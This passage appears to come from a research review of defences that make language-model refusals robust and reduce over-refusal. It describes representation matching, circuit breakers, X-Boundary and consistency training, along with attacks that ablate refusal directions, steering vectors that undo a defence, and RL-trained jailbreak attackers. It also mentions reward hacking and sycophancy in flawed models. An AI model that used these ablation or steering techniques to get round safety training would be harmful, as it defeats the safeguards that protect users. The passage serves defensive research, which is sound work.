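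The choice of direction also affects which model looks safer. When Coalson and Hong replaced the difference in means with a direction found by gradient search, harmful compliance rose from 16% to 37.5% in the DeepRefusal model but fell from 51.5% to 23.5% in the model with latent adversarial training.

### A controlled test of representation matching

In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) avoided several of these problems by training many versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same data and attacking them all in the same way. They asked whether training could spread out the refusal signal by making harmful and harmless prompts look alike on average.

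Their method, representation matching, penalises the distance between the two average activations at every layer:

L_mean = average over layers of ‖ mean(harmful) − mean(harmless) ‖₁

The difference in means is the usual refusal direction, so a low penalty leaves an attacker little to extract. A second loss, distillation, keeps the model's next-token predictions at the end of the prompt close to the original model's, so the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

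The attack removes directions one at a time. After each removal, it reruns the altered model, computes new differences in means and chooses the next direction, because removing one direction can expose another. Merchan and colleagues recorded how many removals it took to bring the refusal rate on harmful prompts below 30%. They counted a model as failed only when the whole 95% interval for that rate was below 30%.

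| Training | Harmless prompts refused before the attack | Removals before refusal failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 4 |
| Example replies only | 6.2% | 5 |
| Distillation only | 3.6% | 5 |
| Matching with distillation | 3.6% | 11 |
| Matching without distillation | 13.8% | more than 20 |
| ReFAT, one pass through the data | 23.8% | 9 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 21.2% | 12 |

Matching with distillation raised the number from 4 to 11 without increasing wrongful refusals. Neither example replies nor distillation alone produced this gain, so it came from the matching loss. Matching without distillation appears even stronger, but that model already refused more harmless prompts at the start.

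The attack had taken directions only from the first 80% of the layers, as Arditi and colleagues did. When Merchan and colleagues let it search every layer, the result reversed. The matched model failed after 3 removals, while the original did not fail within 20.

The original model appeared strong in the second test because the 95% interval for its refusal rate never fell entirely below 30%, but the observed rate first fell below 30% after only two removals. The attack picks the direction that looks best at each step, so an early choice from a late layer can lead to a worse sequence overall. An attacker could run both searches and keep the better result. The original model would then fail after 4 removals and the matched model after 3, so the training gave no protection.

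On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the original model failed after 2 removals and the matched model after 1, even with the restricted search. ReFAT lasted until the fourth removal, but it refused 38.2% of harmless prompts before any attack.

### How training can move a weakness

In the full search of the matched Llama model, the second and third directions came from layers 14 and 15 (the last two, counting from 0), which the restricted search had excluded. Merchan and colleagues think training moved refusal information toward the layers the first attack left out.

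The two losses together favor separating harmful and harmless prompts as late as possible. Distillation requires different predictions for the two kinds of prompt, so their activations must differ by the end of the network. Matching adds a penalty at every layer where the average activations differ. In a sixteen-layer network, a difference that first appears halfway through is penalized at about half the layers, while one that first appears at layer 14 is penalized at only two. Late separation therefore satisfies both losses while preserving the signal an attacker needs.

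Merchan and colleagues scored complete replies with a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and removing the late directions stopped the refusals, not just their usual opening word, "I". The usual worry that late layers may yield a direction for only that word therefore matters less here.

A weakness can also move to a new direction, and an evaluation that reuses the old direction would miss it. After DeepRefusal training, removing the refusal direction computed from the original Llama 2 model produced no harmful compliance. When Xie and colleagues instead removed a new direction computed from the trained model, compliance reached 36.9%. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in a defence that reroutes the refusal signal. Harmful and harmless activations remained separable after rerouting, and removing a newly estimated direction from Llama 3 gave an attack success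 rate of 86%.

### Why probes still detect harm

Linear probes identified harmful prompts with about 99% accuracy in every version of Llama that Merchan and colleagues trained, including the matched ones. A theorem behind their method implies that no linear classifier can beat guessing if the two classes have exactly equal means, but training did not make the means equal. It penalised the gap between them in batches with eight prompts of each kind, and small differences can be enough for a probe.

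If the two averages differ by 4.65 standard deviations along one direction, a probe using that direction is 99% accurate. If training instead spreads the same separation evenly over 16 independent directions, the gap along each is 1.16 standard deviations, and a probe using any one of them is 72% accurate. A probe that combines all 16 is still 99% accurate, because the squares of the gaps along independent directions add up. If an attacker removes ten of the directions, a probe using the remaining six is 92% accurate.

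To refuse only harmful requests, a model must retain some readable signal of harm in its activations. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that the defence has failed or that refusal will survive the loss of its main directions.

### What a test of robustness has to vary

An attacker chooses the direction after the defence is fixed, so a sound test must recompute directions on the trained model, using more than one method and every layer. It must also remove more directions after the first. Merchan and colleagues' matched model refused more often than the original after optimised removal of one direction (68% against 53%), but less often after optimised removal of four (22.2% against 31.2%).

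The strength of the search also needs checking. ReFAT refused 40.8% of harmful prompts after an optimised removal of eight directions, but 75.8% after an optimised removal of sixteen. An attacker could remove the same eight directions plus eight that hardly matter, so the best set of sixteen should lower refusal about as much as the best set of eight. The higher refusal rate with sixteen probably means that the search missed a good set, even though it ran from three starting points.

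Evaluations need to measure refusals of harmless prompts during the attack as well as before it. Merchan and colleagues tested both models on harmful prompts they had not filtered by the model's behaviour. After four removals, the matched model still refused 38.2% of these prompts, compared with 12.2% for the original. But it also refused 23.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2%. The gap between harmful and harmless refusals was 14.8 points for the matched model and 10 for the original, so most of the matched model's apparent advantage came from indiscriminate refusal.

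A model can lose general ability even when it refuses the right prompts. In a separate comparison, Merchan and colleagues combined ReFAT with distillation. The model refused 97% of harmful prompts and 1.6% of harmless ones, and still refused 77.6% of harmful prompts after one removal. Its MMLU score fell by 3.7 points, although neither method alone lowered it by more than half a point.

All the Llama results in this study come from one training run per condition. The reported intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between runs, which *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives reason to expect. An increase from 4 removals to 11 in one pair of models could therefore be partly due to chance. Even a reliable increase would add little work for an attacker, because someone who can edit a model's activations can remove twenty directions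 almost as easily as one.

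## Training a boundary that keeps harmless requests on the right side

Several of the defences that made refusal harder to remove also made models refuse more harmless requests. ReFAT, for example, roughly tripled wrongful refusals in the comparison by Merchan and colleagues. Some increase in these refusals is hard to avoid, because harmless requests that resemble harmful ones tend to lie near the refusal boundary. For example, a question about how methamphetamine damages the body has much in common with a request for instructions to make it.

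### What a wider margin costs

Suppose look-alikes average 3 along the refusal direction and harmful requests average 7, each with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is perfectly sharp and lies at 5. The table shows three ways of changing this model and what happens when an attack pushes every harmful request 2 units toward compliance.

| Change | Look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered after the push |
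|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Boundary moved to 4 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests moved to an average of 8 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Boundary thickened to a 10–90% width of 2.6 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 50% |

Moving the boundary protects against the attack, but the model then refuses seven times as many harmless look-alikes. Moving the harmful requests instead gives the same protection without those extra refusals. Thickening the boundary makes the model refuse more harmless requests and answer more harmful ones. It doesn't help against a push of 2 units, only against longer ones. At 3 units, the thick boundary lets through 76% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for the sharp one.

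Everyday requests, with positions around 0, would stay safely on the compliant side in every row. A defence tested only on everyday requests can therefore appear to have no side effects.

### Training on requests near the boundary

If over-refusal comes mainly from harmless requests near the boundary, those requests should make the best training data for reducing it. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding them. On two-dimensional maps of last-layer activations, harmless requests that models tend to refuse often fell between the clusters of harmful and harmless requests.

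Their method starts with harmful requests in seven languages, and a language model rewrites each one into harmless requests that still sound suspicious. Rewritten requests that several chat models refuse serve as reference points. The team subtracts the average activation of the harmful requests from the average of these reference points, which gives a direction v. If x is a candidate and s is the harmful request it came from, then

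score(x) = cos(h(x) − h(s), v)

where h is the activation after a reduction to fewer dimensions. The candidates with the highest scores went into a benchmark of 8,400 prompts.

Selection made a large difference for some models. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the unselected English prompts and 61% of the selected ones, while an 8B DeepSeek reasoning model refused about 2% of both. In Italian, Llama 2 7B refused only 1% of the selected prompts. The score measures the direction in which rewriting moved a request but not the distance, so a high-scoring prompt may not lie near the boundary. It may only resemble prompts that models were already known to refuse.

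Pan and colleagues achieved small gains with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. On a standard set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell from 52.3% to 50.8% when the training prompts were chosen randomly and to 49.5% when they were selected. On the team's own benchmark, Llama 2's rate fell from 32.6% to 32.3% with random prompts and 31.8% with selected ones. Selection at least roughly doubled the reduction, but nearly all the wrongful refusals remained. The comparison covered only harmless prompts, so the improvement could come from a slightly more lenient refusal threshold.

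### Over-refusal depends on the task

A boundary may be too strict for one kind of request but about right for another. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* tests this by putting sensitive text inside harmless tasks, such as asking Llama 3.1 8B to translate a violent sentence or judge its sentiment. In the largest version of the dataset, the model wrongly refused 37% of translation prompts and 24% of requests to pick out keywords, but fewer than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words.

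Around the middle of the network, activations grouped mainly by task. Prompts the model wrongly refused lay in their own task's cluster, close to prompts it answered rather than near the refused harmful requests. The average difference in activations between wrongly refused and answered prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the usual refusal direction at layer 17, an angle of about 66 degrees.

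That figure comes from only 48 wrongful refusals, all in translation or sentiment analysis. The answered prompts included two other tasks, so part of the measured difference may come from the tasks themselves. In the larger dataset, the cosine was 0.67 for the same model and 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma and Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction captured over-refusal across tasks nearly as well as harmful refusal, with gaps of 6 and 4 percentage points. The gap in Llama was 33 points. Most of the evidence for separate over-refusal directions therefore comes from Llama.

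In that model, the partial overlap makes the refusal direction poorly suited to correcting over-refusal. Ablating it cut wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but cut correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering with a separate correction for each task worked better. It eliminated wrongful refusals and left correct refusals at 30%, still less than half the original rate.

### Circuit breakers

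Another way to protect harmless requests is to leave the decision to refuse alone and interfere with harmful answers instead. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations change course when they begin to process harmful content. Let h_old be an activation in the original model and h_new the activation for the same text in the model under training. The training combines two losses:

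L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h_new, h_old)), on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖, on text whose processing should stay the same

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the first loss pushes harmful activations only until they are at right angles to the originals. During training, the weight on the first loss falls and the weight on the second rises. The harmful examples were mostly answers with the requests removed, because including the requests would have put the model into its usual refusal state.

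Across ten test conditions, average attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B. Llama's rate against prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Conversation quality scores hardly changed. The refusal rate for harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama.

The activations changed as intended. When Llama was given the opening of a harmful answer, its activations began to diverge from the original model's at layer 10, the first layer that the loss covered, and often became much longer. This adds a second obstacle for jailbreaks that get past the refusal boundary. Much of the benefit may come from checking for harm throughout the reply. On a subset of the tests, the average attack success rate was 32.6% for the original Llama, 3.1% with circuit breakers, and 6.8% with a small neural network that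 monitored activations at every token and stopped harmful answers. The small network and circuit breakers wrongly refused requests at the same rate.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) argues that the original tests made circuit breakers look more robust than they are to attacks that alter input embeddings directly.

### Separating harmful requests from their look-alikes

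The side effects of circuit breakers look much larger on harmless look-alikes. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several defences against multi-turn jailbreaks, which approach a harmful subject over a conversation. Circuit breakers raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on one set of look-alikes from 8% to 36%. The team suspected that the training disrupted harmless activations that lay too close to harmful ones.

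X-Boundary keeps both circuit-breaker losses (the team calls the first one the erase loss) and adds look-alikes with helpful answers to the text whose processing should stay the same. It also adds a third loss:

L_separate = ReLU(cos(h_new(refusal of a harmful request), h_old(answered look-alike)))

total loss = c_r L_retain + c_e L_erase + c_s L_separate

The separation loss acts on refusals because the team expects the other two losses to move most harmful activations toward refusal. Pushing refusals away from look-alikes should then push harmful activations away too.

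The table gives success rates for one multi-turn attack and wrongful refusals averaged over four sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Gradient ascent is training that makes harmful answers less likely.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, attack success | Llama 3 8B, look-alikes refused | Qwen2.5 7B, attack success | Qwen2.5 7B, look-alikes refused | Mistral 7B, attack success | Mistral 7B, look-alikes refused |
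|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 8.2% | 70.0% | 12.1% |
| Example refusals | 19.5% | 37.2% | 21.0% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Preference training | 17.5% | 26.7% | 38.0% | 22.8% | 44.5% | 30.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 18.6% | 38.0% | 70.4% | 24.0% | 49.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 34.8% | 15.5% | 31.1% | 15.0% | 45.6% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 14.8% | 17.5% | 11.9% | 16.0% | 19.8% |

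X-Boundary blocked about as many attacks as circuit breakers, with less than half the wrongful refusals. The gap was wider in Qwen2.5 14B, which refused 47.8% of harmless look-alikes with circuit breakers and 7.8% with X-Boundary. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding mostly stayed within a point of the original models' scores. However, Llama's refusal rate on the hardest set of look-alikes still rose from 14% to 29%.

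The method also worked on a reasoning model, a distilled DeepSeek Llama, where it cut the same attack's success rate from 83.5% to 34%. Circuit breakers cut it only to 77.5%.

Most of the improvement over circuit breakers came from the added look-alike data. In Qwen2.5 7B, training the model to keep its activations on look-alikes unchanged lowered wrongful refusals from 31.0% to 19.4%, and adding the separation loss lowered them to 11.9%. Across the three models in the table, the data accounted for 60% to 75% of the reduction. The added look-alikes came from the same source as one of the four test sets, and without the separation loss they helped much less on the two sets written by people. The loss therefore seems to matter most for look-alikes that differ from the training examples.

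Lu and colleagues found that training on more harmless look-alikes reduced over-refusal but made attacks more successful, so look-alikes were no substitute for the separation loss. In one test without that loss, 500 look-alikes cancelled nearly all the protection against multi-turn attacks.

### Matching a jailbreak to the plain request

Consistency training is meant to stop jailbreaks from moving requests between the two groups, while leaving the groups where they are. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions, both of which use pairs of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. Output consistency training teaches the model to answer the jailbreak version as it would the plain one. Activation consistency training, which the paper introduced, instead trains the model's internal activations on the jailbreak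 version to match those on the plain one.

On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training reduced average attack success to 5.7%, but the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless look-alikes. With activation training, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3% of look-alikes. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness. They report that some other settings for output training reduced attack success less but let the model answer more look-alikes.

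*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* applies both methods to five reasoning models. A plain request and its jailbreak version may have no wording in common, so activation training compares only the template tokens after the request, usually about six. At every layer, the training minimises

‖h_new(jailbreak) − h_old(plain request)‖²

summed over those tokens. A second term keeps activations on ordinary harmless requests unchanged. About 100 pairs and 100 harmless requests were enough for each model.

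To test the result, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each request, and one success counted as a break. The table compares the attackers' success rate with accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, output training | Attack success, activation training | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, output training | MMLU, activation training |
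|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 73.5% | 70.1% |

Activation training was at least as robust in every model, which reverses the ranking on Gemini. It also reduced general ability more, by up to 7.9 points in GPT-OSS-20B. The attack success rates of zero call for some caution, because an attacker that learns from successful attacks has little to learn from when none succeed, and the tests did not include gradient-based attacks. MMLU also contains few questions that a model might mistake for harmful requests, so these results do not show how much activation training impairs responses to harmless requests near the boundary.

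The advantage seems to come from determining whether the model will refuse before it starts to reason. The researchers gave each defended model a chain of thought in which the undefended model had reasoned its way to complying. After activation training, all five models still refused at least 98% of these jailbreaks, while most models with output training complied. Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that the chain of thought almost completely determined whether GPT-OSS-20B complied, so activation training had changed the point at which that model's refusal is determined.

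Consistency training can only spread behaviour the model already shows on the plain version of a prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies it to models with known flaws. Activation training reduced reward hacking (exploiting mistakes in how a task is scored) in all 20 comparisons, but it reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken opinions) in only 2 of 20 and made it worse on average.

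### The defence as a single direction

Activation training changed Qwen3-8B's activations in a simple way. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations on jailbreaks from the trained model's at the shared tokens, averaged the differences and scaled the average to length one. They then added the resulting direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from the trained model's.

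| Steering strength | Jailbreaks refused, original model with direction added | Jailbreaks refused, trained model with direction subtracted | Harmless requests refused, original model with direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

At a strength of 10, the two models had nearly swapped behaviour. A direction that can reproduce the defence can also undo it, so someone able to edit activations could defeat the training with a single vector. Fail-closed training tries to remove this kind of weakness.

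The direction was selective at moderate strengths, but at the highest strength the original model refused about a fifth of harmless requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, a strength of 20 had a similar effect, but the model also refused 56.1% of harmless requests. The effect was only partial in the other three models. In Gemma, for example, adding the direction raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to 34%, but subtracting it did not weaken the defence.

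### Whether the boundary became thicker

None of these studies measured the width of the refusal boundary before and after training. Lu and colleagues come closest to describing its geometry. They measured angles between average activations and used t-SNE to map activations in two dimensions. X-Boundary increased the angle between look-alikes and refusals, and the clusters on the maps moved apart. These results show how the groups are positioned, but not where the model switches from answering to refusing or how quickly it does so.

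Their success rates still allow a rough estimate. If every failed attack on Llama 3 8B counts as a refusal, the figures in the table imply a d′ of 1.1 for the original model, 1.4 with circuit breakers and 2.0 with X-Boundary. The threshold c falls from 0.8 to −0.3 with circuit breakers, but only to about 0 with X-Boundary. Circuit breakers therefore mainly made the model stricter, while X-Boundary made it somewhat stricter and also somewhat better at telling the groups apart. A thicker boundary alone would lower d′, so X-Boundary's improvement is more likely to come from moving the groups apart or making each one less scattered.

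The steering results for Qwen3-8B allow a more direct comparison because they cover the same model before and after activation training. If we interpolate between the tested strengths, refusals of jailbreaks rise from 10% to 90% over about 6.5 units in the original model and fall from 90% to 10% over about 6.8 units in the trained model. The original model needs a push of about 4.4 units toward refusal to refuse half of the jailbreaks, and the trained model needs about 5.7 units toward compliance to answer half. By this estimate, training moved jailbreaks about 10 units across the boundary and barely changed the boundary's width.

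The estimate uses only four strengths, and its curves pool many requests, so it could miss a moderate change in the width for individual requests. It is consistent with the training, which rewards placing a jailbreak where the plain request already lies. The separation and rerouting losses also act only on the position of activations, and none of these methods includes a loss that rewards a more gradual switch between answering and refusing.
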